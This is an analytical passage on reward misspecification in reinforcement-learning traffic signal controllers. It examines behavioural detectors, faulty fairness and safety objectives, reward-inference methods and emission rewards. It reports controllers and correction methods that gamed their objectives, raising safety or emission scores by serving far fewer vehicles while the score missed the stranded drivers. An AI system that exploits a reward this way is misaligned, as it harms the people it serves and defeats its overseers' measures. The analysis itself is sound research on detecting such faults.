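A city without a deployment score can still observe what a controller does. In 2022, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested whether a policy's behavior can reveal that it is harmful, using simulated cars and the COVID policymaker. For each task, the researchers chose a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network whose results people had found acceptable but not optimal. A detector then had to pick out harmful policies among networks of other sizes without seeing the true reward.

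The detectors ran the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compared the probabilities that it and the trusted policy gave to each action in the current state. They measured the difference with one of two standard formulas, the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. The final score was either the mean of these measurements over the run or the gap between the largest and the smallest.

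One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by its true reward, and the team dropped the ambiguous ones. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Fault in the training reward | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
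|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weight | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, speed measured only near it | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, speed replaces commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weight | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did little better than guessing on at least one task, and none was best on every task. In the COVID task, the closest case to an unmeasured term, the detector based on the range worked well, but those based on means did not. This may be because the harmful policies differed from the trusted one in only a few important decisions, such as imposing restrictions early, and averaging over 200 days would dilute those differences. A city would not know in advance which kind of difference to expect.

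The researchers also report each detector's F-1 score, using the threshold that made it highest. This score combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. The scores make the detectors look better than they are. On the first task all three detectors reach 0.824, the same score as flagging all ten policies without looking at them. The range detector also only matches flagging every policy on two other tasks, so this applies to five of the fifteen results. The samples are also small. With seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, there are only 21 pairs to compare, so reversing a single pair changes the AUROC by almost five percentage points.

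For a signal controller such as DQN, which always picks the phase with the highest estimated value, the mean Hellinger distance is the share of sampled decisions on which the two policies disagree. A city could calculate it using its existing signal plan as the trusted policy. A high figure would show that the new controller behaves differently, as the city intended. A controller that halved both queues and near-collisions might disagree with the old plan as often as one that halved queues by making near-collisions more frequent. An engineer could use the distance to choose which hours of traffic to inspect, but would still need to measure harm separately.

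### A fairness objective that favoured gridlock

The tests so far treat the city's objective as correct and look for faults in the training reward. Al Rafi and colleagues found that their first fairness objective was itself wrong. It penalized queues and the largest gap between approaches in the number of vehicles served. At a gridlocked junction, few vehicles leave from any approach, so that gap is close to zero. The objective therefore scored a gridlocked policy above a fair one.

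This can happen with the benchmark's present weights of 0.5 on queues and 2.0 on fairness. As an invented example, suppose the gridlocked junction has a queue cost of 1.0 and a fairness cost of 0, and a well-run junction has a queue cost of 0.2 and a fairness cost of 0.5. The weighted total is 0.5 for the gridlocked junction and 1.1 for the well-run one, so the gridlocked junction scores better.

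Al Rafi and colleagues kept the fairness formula unchanged and added waiting time to the objective with a weight of 1.0. Waiting costs are orders of magnitude higher in gridlock. If they are 30 in the gridlocked junction and 0.3 in the well-run one, the totals become 30.5 and 1.4. By the standards of Knox and colleagues, this is a legitimate use of trial and error, because the designers learned something about what they wanted from the policy's behaviour and changed the objective only to express it.

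The repaired objective can still penalize poor traffic flow too little. On the three-junction Cologne network, DQN's fairness oracle scores slightly better than direct transfer, but its average trip takes 121 seconds instead of 71, and it serves 2,650 vehicles instead of 2,808.

### A safety objective that rewards serving fewer cars

The safety objective, which weights queues at 0.5 and near-collisions at 2.0, seems to have a similar fault. The table compares how many vehicles get through per hour under direct transfer and under the oracle trained for safety.

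| Network | DQN: direct transfer | DQN: safety oracle | PressLight: direct transfer | PressLight: safety oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne 1 | 1,994 | 1,001 | 1,995 | 1,001 |
| Hangzhou 1×1 | 1,952 | 1,011 | 1,954 | 1,022 |
| Ingolstadt 7 | 2,950 | 1,302 | 2,691 | 1,912 |
| Ingolstadt 1 | 1,704 | 1,236 | 1,705 | 1,154 |
| Cologne 3 | 2,808 | 2,220 | 2,812 | 2,803 |
| Tempe 16 | 20,964 | 20,551 | 20,853 | 20,298 |
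| Tempe 1×1 | 1,836 | 1,831 | 1,834 | 1,831 |
| Bullhead 1 | 1,374 | 1,375 | 1,372 | 1,376 |
| Bullhead 3 | 4,189 | 4,193 | 4,142 | 4,197 |

On four networks, the safety oracles of both controllers serve between 27 and 56 per cent fewer vehicles than direct transfer. On Cologne 3, only the DQN oracle shows this drop. On the Tempe and Bullhead City networks, the number of vehicles served hardly changes. Al Rafi and colleagues publish these counts but do not describe them as a sign of a fault in the objective, so that diagnosis is an inference from their figures.

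The single Cologne junction provides the clearest evidence. Under DQN's safety oracle, the average trip takes 371 seconds, compared with 55 under direct transfer, and there are 74 near-collisions, compared with about 1,290. The PressLight oracle has the same results in every published column, including fuel use and the difference between approaches. Two separately trained networks are unlikely to produce identical results unless they found the same very simple policy, such as keeping one phase green for almost the whole hour. Cars on the favoured roads would then rarely brake for a red light, and cars on the other roads would stand still, so few drivers would close quickly on the car ahead.

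The queue term should penalize such a policy, but it counts only some of the vehicles the policy delays. About 1,000 fewer vehicles get through in the hour. If that backlog built up steadily, it would average about 500 vehicles, but the reported average queue is 51. SUMO keeps a vehicle out of the network until there is room for it on its first road, so most of the missing vehicles are probably waiting outside, where the queue term doesn't count them. At the single Ingolstadt junction, DQN's safety oracle serves 468 fewer vehicles than direct transfer, while the average queue grows only from 1.2 to 2.8.

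The published scores for the Cologne junction fit a penalty of roughly 0.00625 for each vehicle in the average queue and 0.00056 for each near-collision. Moving from direct transfer to the DQN oracle increases the queue penalty by about 0.26 and reduces the near-collision penalty by about 0.68, which matches the reported improvement from −0.780 to −0.362. If the queue term also included the vehicles outside the network, the oracle's penalty would rise by nearly 3, making the policy far worse than direct transfer.

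These figures also imply how much queueing the objective treats as equal to one near-collision. An average queue of one vehicle over an hour is one vehicle-hour of queueing, so the Cologne objective treats a near-collision as equal to one car queueing for about five minutes. At the single Tempe junction, where the penalty per queued vehicle is about 0.0025, the equivalent is about 13 minutes. The weights are the same at both junctions, so the difference must come from how the benchmark calculates the queue component, perhaps as an average over lanes. A city would have to decide whether it wants these trade-offs, which are not obvious from the weights of 0.5 and 2.0.

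On Cologne 3, the objective gives a higher score to a policy that holds traffic back than to one that does not, a ranking few cities would share. DQN's oracle serves a fifth fewer vehicles than direct transfer, with an average trip of 190 seconds, and scores −0.210. PressLight's oracle serves almost all vehicles, with an average trip of 75 seconds, and scores −0.236.

At the single Hangzhou junction, the safety oracles serve about half the traffic, but the corrected policies that beat them serve the usual number of vehicles. The objective ranks the oracles above direct transfer but not above the best available policy, so their training must also have stalled at a poor solution.

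Like the oracles, policies chosen by the correction methods can exploit the fault. At the single Ingolstadt junction, with both controllers, all three methods chose policies for safety that serve between 1,138 and 1,206 vehicles instead of about 1,700. These policies score better than direct transfer, so anyone reading only the scores would count this as a success.

The fault does not generally explain the large safety regrets. On the four Tempe and Bullhead City networks, where the oracles serve nearly all the traffic, the safety oracle's cost is lower than direct transfer's by a median of 58 per cent with PressLight and 52 per cent with DQN. Both figures are slightly above the medians for all ten networks.

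Dividing near-collisions by the number of vehicles served would not fix the objective, because the rate under PressLight at the single Cologne junction would still fall from 0.65 to 0.07 per vehicle. The objective needs to penalize the controller for vehicles it fails to serve, either by counting the vehicles outside the network or by adding a waiting-time term like the one in the fairness objective. The fairness oracles at that junction serve 1,997 vehicles, which suggests that a waiting-time term would help, although the two objectives also differ in other ways.

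Designers can look for this kind of fault before training an oracle by scoring a few deliberately bad policies, such as one that never changes the lights. At the Cologne junction, where the fixed-time controller scores −1.199 on safety, a policy that strands half the traffic and scores −0.362 would have stood out.

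## Estimating the hidden objective from deployment scores

Engineers who suspect their controller learned the wrong objective can use deployment scores to look for a better one. They deploy several policies, work out from the scores which costs matter, then reweight the costs and retrain in the simulator. Al Rafi and colleagues found no existing method for this, so they assembled three from standard techniques.

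All three start from the policy that direct transfer deploys. Each may use up to 300 more one-hour episodes, at most 100 of them in SUMO, where each episode yields only one score.

### Three correction methods

Reward inference estimates the city's weights and then trains on them:

1. For each cost component, train a short probe policy in CityFlow that tries to lower that component alone.
2. Deploy the probes in SUMO and record each one's component costs and score.
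3. Use ridge regression to find the weights that best explain the scores.
4. Train again in CityFlow with those weights.
5. Deploy whichever candidate scores best in SUMO, with the original policy among the candidates.

(*A Fully Data-Driven Approach for Realistic Traffic Signal Control* (2023) uses "reward inference" differently, for a model that estimates the reward itself from coarse traffic data.)

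Multi-objective training skips the estimation and tries a fixed grid of weightings:

1. List every component alone, every pair of components mixed, and one equal mixture of all of them.
2. Train a policy in CityFlow on each weighting.
3. Score the policies in SUMO and deploy the best.

With k components, the grid has k + k(k − 1)/2 + 1 weightings, which is 7 for three components and 22 for six. Al Rafi and colleagues don't give the number they used, but CityFlow can compute at least six of the benchmark's components (queue, delay, waiting, fairness, pressure and the rate of phase changes). With 22 weightings, each policy would get fewer than 13 training episodes, compared with 200 for the original policy.

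Dynamic reward shaping chooses its weightings one at a time:

1. Choose a set of weights and briefly fine-tune the original policy on them in CityFlow.
2. Score the result in SUMO.
3. Use all the scores so far to choose the next weights, and repeat.
4. Deploy the policy with the best score.

The choice of the next weights uses Bayesian optimization. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the score for any untried weights, along with a standard deviation that grows with the distance from weights already tried. The method picks the weights with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far. If the model predicts a score of μ with standard deviation σ and the best score so far is f, this is

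EI = (μ − f)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − f)/σ

and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the best score so far is −1.10. One set of weights has a predicted score of −1.08 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has −1.15 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The expected improvements are about 0.02 and 0.06. The method therefore tries the second set, although its predicted score is lower, because its larger standard deviation makes a large gain more likely.

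Of the three methods, only reward inference can return to the original policy. The other two deploy their best new policy even when direct transfer scored higher.

### Fitting weights to a few scores

In reward inference, each probe provides one equation. Let row k of a matrix X hold the component costs of probe k, and let entry k of a vector y hold its total cost, which is the deployment score with the sign reversed. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimize

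‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

and the solution is

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. The first part of the sum measures how badly the weights explain the scores. The second part penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

One probe per component gives exactly as many scores as unknown weights. Without the penalty, a fit could usually match every score perfectly, and a small error in one score could produce huge weights with opposite signs. The penalty prevents this but also biases the estimated weights.

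Traffic makes the problem worse because queues, delay and waiting tend to rise together. Suppose the true weights are 0.5 on queues and 1.0 on waiting. One probe has normalized costs of 0.2 for both, and another has 0.4 for both. Their total costs are 0.3 and 0.6. Any two weights that add up to 1.5 fit these totals exactly. Ridge regression divides the weight evenly, and with λ = 0.1 it gives 0.6 to each. The new training reward then overweights queues relative to waiting.

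Ridge regression shrinks some weights far more than others, which can change which policy is best, whereas shrinking every weight by the same factor would not. If the components are uncorrelated across the probes and the fit includes a constant, ridge regression multiplies each true weight by s/(s + λ), where s is the sum of the component's squared deviations from its average. With λ = 0.1, a component with s = 4 keeps 98 per cent of its weight and one with s = 0.05 keeps only a third. A component that hardly differs between the probes therefore nearly disappears from the new reward, however much the city cares about it. This is a good reason to train each probe on a single component, because such extreme policies are more likely to differ.

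Deploying the same probe twice in the benchmark adds no information, because SUMO returns the same score. Engineers could instead deploy versions of each probe from different stages of its training to get more equations within the limit of 100 SUMO episodes.

They could also ask for more than one score per run. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides an episode into m equal segments and gives the learner a noisy sum of the rewards in each. With m = 1, this is the benchmark's single score per hour. If a city scored every five minutes, one hour would provide 12 equations, and the mix of queues and waiting would probably differ between quiet and busy periods. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies such feedback in a linear model, including whether it helps to divide the episode according to what happened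 in it rather than equally. For traffic, that might mean starting a new segment when a side street begins to fill.

The 2025 model assumes that each step's reward depends only on the current state and action. The benchmark's fairness and near-collision costs don't easily fit this assumption, because both depend on counts that run from the start of the hour. A city would have to restart these counts in every segment or include them in the state.

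### A missing term changes the other weights

More scores don't help if the regression leaves out a cost that affects them. Al Rafi and colleagues don't specify which components their regression includes. It seems to include only those that both simulators compute, because they describe the method as recovering w, the weights on these components, and use α for the weights on SUMO-only terms. If so, the regression omits carbon dioxide and near-collisions.

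Statisticians call the result omitted-variable bias. Suppose the city's cost is

K = w_V V + w_H H

where V is a visible component and H is the unmeasured term. Across the probes, the best straight line relating the two is H = c + bV, with an error e that is uncorrelated with V. Substituting this into the city's cost gives

K = w_H c + (w_V + w_H b)V + w_H e

A regression of K on V and a constant therefore estimates the weight on V as w_V + w_H b, apart from any shrinkage. If the city's weights are 0.5 on queues and 2.0 on near-collisions, and near-collisions rise by 0.8 for each unit of queue cost, the estimated weight on queues is 0.5 + 2.0 × 0.8 = 2.1.

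This weight is wrong for queues themselves, but it may be useful for training because it includes the harm that usually accompanies queues. It can help only when there are several visible components to balance. If queues are the only visible component, weights of 2.1 and 0.5 lead to the same policy.

The three-policy example can show the regression finding a useful reweighting. Policies A, B and C have visible costs of 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0, switching costs S of 3, 1 and 1, and real costs of 3.0, 2.2 and 2.6. Fitting the real costs gives

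1.15 + 0.5V + 0.45S

The fitted weights reproduce all three real costs and rank B as the best policy. However, the weight on V is half its true value of 1, and the weight on switching is 0.45 even though the city's real objective does not penalize switching itself.

Now suppose that training on these weights finds a fourth policy, D, with V = 1.1 and S = 0.4. The formula predicts a cost of 1.88, lower than B's. But D keeps its lights green for so long that fast-moving traffic often meets a late change to red, and its near-collision cost is 0.9. Its real cost is 1.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.9, much higher than predicted, even though the formula was correct for every policy used to fit it.

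Training makes such failures more likely because it searches for policies with low predicted costs, including policies unlike any of the probes. The method in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) learns from a single categorical rating of each episode and assumes a known list of episode features. If that list omits near-collisions, a person's rating of an hour of traffic can still reflect them, and the learner will then attribute their effect to the listed features.

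In the benchmark's results, the relation holds in one case and breaks in another. For each case in the table, a line is fitted to the average queues and total costs of the distinct policies that direct transfer and the three correction methods deployed with PressLight. The line is used to predict the oracle's total cost from its average queue.

| Network and objective | Cost per extra queued vehicle | Oracle's predicted cost | Oracle's actual cost |
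|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou 1×1, emission | +0.043 | 1.762 | 1.757 |
| Tempe 1×1, safety | −0.063 | 0.303 | 0.120 |

At the Hangzhou junction, policies with shorter queues also emit less carbon dioxide, and the fitted line correctly predicts the score of a policy whose queue is shorter than any used to fit it. At the Tempe junction, the policies with shorter queues cause more near-collisions, so the fitted weight on queues is negative. Training with that weight would reward the controller for making drivers wait. The safety oracle has a shorter queue and fewer near-collisions than all three policies used to fit the line, which the line cannot predict.

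These lines use final policies because Al Rafi and colleagues don't publish the probe scores. For safety at the Tempe junction, reward inference kept the original policy with both controllers, which means its retrained policies did no better there.

Including the unmeasured terms in the regression would remove the bias if the deployment environment reports them separately and the probes differ enough. The engineers might then learn that near-collisions have a weight of exactly 2.0, but they still could not use that weight in CityFlow.

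### What the methods achieved

Al Rafi and colleagues report that, across all networks, objectives and both controllers, only reward inference has a lower median regret than direct transfer. The medians, calculated from their published scores, are 0.20 for reward inference, 0.31 for direct transfer, 0.35 for dynamic reward shaping and 0.40 for multi-objective training. They are only a rough guide because the scores have different scales on different networks.

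The number of cases in which each method improved on direct transfer gives a different impression:

| Controller and network | Reward inference | Multi-objective training | Dynamic reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| PressLight, one junction | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| DQN, one junction | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| PressLight, several junctions | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| DQN, several junctions | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
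| All cases | 42 of 80 | 33 of 80 | 43 of 80 |

Dynamic reward shaping improved the score in one more case than reward inference did, but it made the score worse in the other 37. Reward inference kept the original policy in the 38 cases it did not improve. Multi-objective training made the score worse in 47 cases.

Much of reward inference's advantage therefore comes from being able to fall back on the original policy. If the other two methods could do the same, each would have a median regret of 0.23, close to reward inference's 0.20. Al Rafi and colleagues link its success to its estimates of the hidden weights, as part of their wider finding that methods that estimate what changed tend to do best. For the reward gap, the evidence for this is weak unless all three methods have the same fallback.

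Unmeasured terms probably explain little of the poor results on networks with several junctions. On the efficiency objective, which CityFlow can compute in full, multi-objective training and dynamic reward shaping each did worse than direct transfer in nine of ten cases. Brief retraining on a changed reward seems to have damaged controllers that had taken 200 episodes to train. New policies that coordinate several junctions well in CityFlow may also behave differently in SUMO.

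Results on single junctions are more informative about the methods themselves. The next table gives the median share of direct transfer's regret that each method removed across the five single-junction networks. Each cell lists the figure for PressLight first, then DQN.

| Objective | Unmeasured term? | Reward inference | Multi-objective training | Dynamic reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | No | 65% / 59% | 46% / 48% | 49% / 52% |
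| Fairness | No | 71% / 81% | 64% / 46% | 47% / 71% |
| Emission | Yes | 40% / 37% | 56% / 26% | 72% / 37% |
| Safety | Yes | 1% / 16% | 46% / 60% | 38% / 54% |

Reward inference does best on the two objectives that CityFlow can compute and worst on safety, which is the pattern omitted-variable bias would produce. The pattern may be partly chance, because there were only five junctions and one training run for each. The other methods train candidate policies and keep the one that scores best, without modeling the reason for its score, so a missing term cannot distort their estimates. However, they can find only policies that some weighting of the visible components produces.

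Shorter trips alone can remove much of the emission regret, so the emission results don't show that the methods inferred that carbon dioxide was part of the city's objective. At the single Hangzhou junction, PressLight's dynamic reward shaping cut the average trip from 120.5 to 101.3 seconds and emissions from 425.7 to 364.0 kilograms.

### A success and a failure of dynamic reward shaping

The fairness results for Bullhead City show how much one method can vary between two networks in the same city.

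| Network and controller | Direct transfer | Reward inference | Multi-objective training | Dynamic reward shaping | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead 1, PressLight | −10.098 | −2.901 | −2.878 | −1.919 | −0.671 |
| Bullhead 1, DQN | −9.056 | −2.219 | −2.581 | −1.738 | −0.632 |
| Bullhead 3, PressLight | −36.046 | −36.046 | −58.894 | −131.209 | −3.910 |
| Bullhead 3, DQN | −23.596 | −20.067 | −18.558 | −19.936 | −3.527 |

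At the single junction, dynamic reward shaping removed 87 per cent of the regret with both controllers. But PressLight's fairer policy made the average trip 18 seconds longer and raised near-collisions from 160 to 625. The fairness objective gives near-collisions no weight, so the search did not select against them. The oracle achieved a better fairness score with 210 near-collisions and shorter trips than direct transfer, so improving fairness did not require longer trips or this many near-collisions.

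On the three-junction network, the same method made PressLight's score more than three times as bad. The average trip rose from 147 to 227 seconds, and 747 fewer vehicles got through in the hour. Even the fixed-time controller scores −28.561 there. The method improved DQN's score on the same network and objective, so neither the street layout nor the hidden weights can fully explain the failure.

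The method had already scored its candidates in SUMO before the final deployment, so comparing the best candidate's score with direct transfer's would have been enough to reveal the failure and reject that candidate. A city could make this check with little extra work, since it already knows how its current controller performs.

### Better scores from serving fewer vehicles

A fallback based on the score cannot protect against a fault in the score. Reward inference improved the safety score in eight of the 20 cases. In four of these, its policy served 29 to 49 per cent fewer vehicles than direct transfer, exploiting the same fault in the safety objective as some oracles did. With PressLight at the single Cologne junction, the score improved from −0.787 to −0.382 while the average trip grew from 57 to 364 seconds.

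This also happened once on the emission objective. On the seven-junction Ingolstadt network, reward inference with DQN improved the score from −0.760 to −0.660, and total emissions fell by 21 per cent. But the network served 26 per cent fewer vehicles, so emissions per vehicle served rose by about 6 per cent. The average trip time rose from 83 to 130 seconds. Like the safety objective, the emission objective does not fully account for drivers who never get through the network.

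A method that is better at optimizing deployment scores will find such faults more often. Before the search, engineers could set a minimum number of vehicles that any candidate must serve, and reject candidates below it regardless of their scores.

### Choosing and judging a policy on the same hour

All three methods choose a policy by its score in SUMO, and Al Rafi and colleagues report the same score as the result. The score is correct for the one hour of traffic that SUMO repeats, but it is probably too high for other traffic, as is the oracle's.

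This effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose all the candidates have the same average score, and their hourly scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best of seven will score about 1.35σ above its own average in the hour used to choose it, and the best of 100, the most candidates the SUMO limit allows, will score about 2.5σ above. Real candidates share the same traffic and much of their training, so the effect would usually be smaller.

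The researchers did not choose the direct transfer policy by its score, so it lacks this advantage, and the correction methods look somewhat better by comparison. The oracle does have the advantage, so it is unclear whether the regret estimates are too high or too low.

Extra training could also explain the improvements. For delayed signals, the benchmark includes a control that receives the same extra simulated training as the other methods but ignores the delay. The benchmark has no equivalent control for the reward gap. Such a control would continue training the original policy on its usual reward, score several versions in SUMO and deploy the best. Reward inference would have to beat this control before anyone could attribute the whole gain to the estimated weights.

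The guarantee that reward inference never does worse than direct transfer also depends on SUMO being able to repeat a run exactly. On a street, engineers would have to compare policies on different days. If each score varies randomly with standard deviation σ, a new policy that is truly worse than the old one by σ will still score better in about 24 per cent of single comparisons. Repeated trials reduce this risk but take more days on a real junction, some of them under policies that turn out to be worse.

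In the benchmark, researchers could address the selection problem by using several different hours of traffic. They would choose each policy on some of the hours and report its score on the others, and do the same for the oracle.

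## Adding a stand-in for the missing term to training

Besides inferring weights from deployment scores, designers can add a stand-in for the missing term to the training reward. The stand-in can come from a simulator that computes emissions or a model fitted to deployment data, or it can be a penalty on behaviour that they know causes the harm.

### Training in a simulator that computes emissions

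The most direct remedy is to train in SUMO and use its emission figures as the reward. Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023), in *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, tried this at a single simulated crossing. Their DQN controller received the positions and speeds of approaching cars and chose between two green phases every five seconds. They trained it separately on six rewards: emissions, average speed, queue length, braking, queue length combined with braking, and queue length combined with speed.

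The controller trained on emissions improved only during the first one-hour episode, and it ended with higher carbon dioxide emissions than the controller trained on speed. The table shows how closely each reward followed emissions across the training episodes. Kendall's τ is −1 when a higher reward always comes with lower emissions, and +1 when it always comes with higher emissions.

| Training reward | Kendall's τ | Effect on emissions |
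|---|---|---|
| Emissions | −1.000 | Early reduction, then no progress |
| Speed | −0.832 | Large reduction |
| Queue | −0.361 | Some reduction |
| Braking | +0.505 | No reduction |
| Queue and braking | −0.893 | Largest reduction |

The emission reward has a perfect correlation by definition, so it failed for some reason other than measuring the wrong thing. Schumacher and colleagues call it expressive but not informative, meaning that it ranks episodes correctly, but training on it leaves emissions well above the lowest that any of their controllers reached. To explain this, they suggest that the controller found an easy early improvement and overfitted to its first data.

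### Why a correct reward can be hard to learn from

Schumacher and colleagues' published settings suggest another explanation. DQN values an action by adding the immediate reward to a stored estimate of later rewards. They updated the stored estimate only every 10,000 decisions, in training runs of about 20,000. For the first half of training, the estimate came from an untrained network, so the controller could learn little beyond the immediate reward. In the second half, it could learn to account for the reward from about one more decision.

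Emissions are misleading over such a short horizon. By SUMO's formula, the default petrol car emits about 13 grams in five seconds of idling and about 35 grams in the five seconds it takes to reach 48 kilometres an hour. Keeping the light red therefore looks cleaner, although the waiting car will still have to pull away later. Average speed rises as soon as the cars move, so it rewards the right action immediately. Nobody has tested this explanation on this crossing, and it doesn't explain why the queue reward also did poorly. But Sim2Signal's emission oracles emitted about as little as the efficiency oracles, after training for 200 episodes instead of about 28 and with queues also included in their reward.

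Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, provide a clearer example of two rewards with the same goal and very different results. They trained one DQN controller on −w, where w is the current waiting time, and another on the fall in waiting time since the previous step. Over a long run, the discounted return from the second reward is

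Σ γᵗ⁻¹(wₜ₋₁ − wₜ) = w₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹wₜ

where both sums start at t = 1. The right-hand side is the return from the first reward, multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by the starting value w₀. The two rewards therefore rank policies in the same order, apart from effects at the end of an episode. Yet average waiting was 320.1 seconds with the first and 4.4 seconds with the second.

A likely reason is that −w mostly reflects the backlog from earlier decisions, while the change in w shows more clearly what the latest decision did. Total emissions have a similar weakness because they depend heavily on how many cars have arrived. Designers could reward the fall in the emission rate instead, but this would still penalize the controller when a queue pulls away.

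### Ordinary traffic rewards that lower emissions

Rewarding speed worked better than rewarding emissions at the crossing Schumacher and colleagues studied, so a designer might look for a reward that CityFlow can compute and that happens to lower emissions. Their results suggest that such a reward needs careful tuning. They tried nine weightings of each reward mixture and trained six controllers on each weighting. Equal weights on queue and braking gave the lowest emissions in both steady and changing traffic, while weightings close to all queue or all braking did much worse. With queue and speed, emissions were low only when the queue weight was zero or nearly zero.

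These results would have been hard to predict from how each reward performed alone. The queue and braking rewards each did poorly alone but worked best together, and adding queue length to the successful speed reward made the results worse. Choosing the weights also required SUMO's emission figures, so a designer could use the final mixture in CityFlow but would first have to find the weights somewhere that emissions can be computed.

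Mundane and colleagues also found that a speed reward lowers emissions. Their reward is the average of each vehicle's mass times its speed, which reduces to average speed when all vehicles have the same mass. The table shows means over three seeds at one SUMO junction, with standard deviations for carbon dioxide.

| Training reward | Carbon dioxide | Vehicles served | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
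| Queue length | 16.8 ± 1.0 kg | 654 | 9.3 s |
| Change in waiting time | 16.2 ± 1.8 kg | 656 | 4.4 s |
| Average speed | 14.3 ± 0.7 kg | 664 | 16.7 s |

The speed reward cut emissions by 15 per cent compared with the queue reward, but vehicles waited longer than with either the queue reward or the reward based on the change in waiting time. Its emissions advantage over the waiting-time reward is less certain, because the difference is less than twice its standard error. The version of the speed reward that uses real masses, which gives lorries and buses more influence, has no clear advantage. In mixed traffic, emissions were 12.5 kilograms with this version and 12.8 kilograms with the waiting-time reward, with standard deviations of more than 5 kilograms, and the text describes the result as a single-seed run.

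In *EcoLight* (2021), Agand, Iskrov and Chen proposed another way to favour heavy vehicles. They kept an ordinary reward based on queues, waiting time or pressure, but weighted each vehicle by how much it pollutes. In the fuller version, *Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Intelligent Traffic Signal Controls with Optimized CO2 emissions* (2023), they used a search in SUMO to choose the weights, counting a heavy vehicle as three cars and a bus as two. They then compared weighted and unweighted rewards using three learning algorithms and three traffic mixes.

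| Traffic mix | Cases where weighting lowered emissions | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cars only | 4 of 9 | −3% to +59% |
| 10% mix | 6 of 9 | −50% to +99% |
| 40% mix | 7 of 9 | −24% to +3% |

The first row is a check on the others. If all the vehicles are ordinary cars and each type has a fixed weight, the weighted and unweighted rewards should lead to the same best policy. The 59 per cent increase must then come from chance in training or from a change in the reward's scale. The results for the 40 per cent mix are more consistent and suggest a real benefit, although it is unclear from the paper whether 40 or 60 per cent of the vehicles in that mix were heavier types.

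The choice of learning algorithm and basic reward mattered more than the weights. In the 40 per cent mix, the best weighted controller emitted 53 per cent less than fixed-time signals, but the same controller without the weights emitted 44 per cent less. In *Impact of Deep RL-based Traffic Signal Control on Air Quality*, Haydari, Zhang and colleagues found that a rule with no training can reduce emissions more than trained controllers. They used SUMO to train controllers for ten junctions in downtown San Francisco, with a reward based on the change in waiting time. Over a simulated day, emissions around the junctions were 146 kilograms with the trained controllers, 255 with fixed-time signals and 128 with the queue-based rule MaxPressure. The four controllers they compared ranked in the same order on waiting time as on carbon dioxide. A team should therefore try MaxPressure before it develops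 an emission reward.

### What it takes to model emissions across a city

A single junction with default vehicles needs little data, but a city that wants emission figures for its own streets needs much more. Jayawardana and colleagues modelled 16,334 junctions with traffic lights in ten US cities for IntersectionZoo, their benchmark for fuel-saving driving. Their sources show what such a project involves:

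| What they modelled | Source |
|---|---|
| Lanes, turn lanes and speed limits | OpenStreetMap |
| Road gradients | US geological surveys |
| Traffic volume | Annual average daily counts from transport departments |
| Vehicle type, age and fuel | Databases of the US emission model MOVES |
| Temperature and humidity | National Centers for Environmental Information |
| Human driving | A car-following model calibrated on recorded driving |
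| Signal timing | A search for the best fixed-time plan |

Some of these inputs are rough. The researchers used standard conversion rates to turn daily traffic counts into peak and off-peak flows, and the signal plans are optimized and may not be the ones the cities use. A city evaluating a new controller would want to compare it with its actual plans.

Even with emissions in the reward, the learning algorithms reduced them only modestly. The algorithms controlled the speed of one third of the cars, and their reward combined speed, stopping and carbon dioxide. The best one cut emissions by 4.5 per cent in Atlanta but did not reduce them in Salt Lake City. A simple rule that lets cars glide towards a red light cut them by 2.3 per cent in Atlanta and 1.0 per cent in Salt Lake City. These figures include reductions only from approaches where throughput did not fall, and assume ordinary human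 driving on the others. This prevents a policy from getting credit for serving fewer cars, as the safety oracles did in Sim2Signal.

### Fitting a cost model to deployment data

A team that wants to keep CityFlow's speed can instead add a learned estimate of the missing cost:

1. Record vehicle movements and the measured cost under several different signal policies.
2. Fit a model that predicts the cost from features CityFlow also computes, such as waiting time and number of stops.
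3. Subtract the weighted prediction from the training reward and retrain in CityFlow.
4. Deploy the new policy for a trial and compare the predictions with fresh measurements.
5. If the errors are large, add the new data and repeat from step 2.

This method requires measuring the missing term directly, for example with exhaust sensors, and each round requires another deployment. But it provides far more detail than methods that use only episode scores. If the sensors can attribute emissions to individual vehicles, an hour at the single Cologne junction provides about 2,000 observations instead of one.

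The earlier derivation of the regret limit also shows which prediction errors matter. Let Ĥ be the predicted cost and Δ = H − Ĥ the amount by which the model underestimates the true cost. If training finds the policy π̂ with the lowest V + aĤ, then

regret(π̂) ≤ a[Δ(π̂) − Δ(π*)]

If the model underestimates every policy's cost by the same amount, the error cancels out when policies are compared. Regret arises when the model underestimates the trained policy's cost by more than the best policy's. As with weights fitted to deployment scores, training tends to find policies whose predicted cost is too low.

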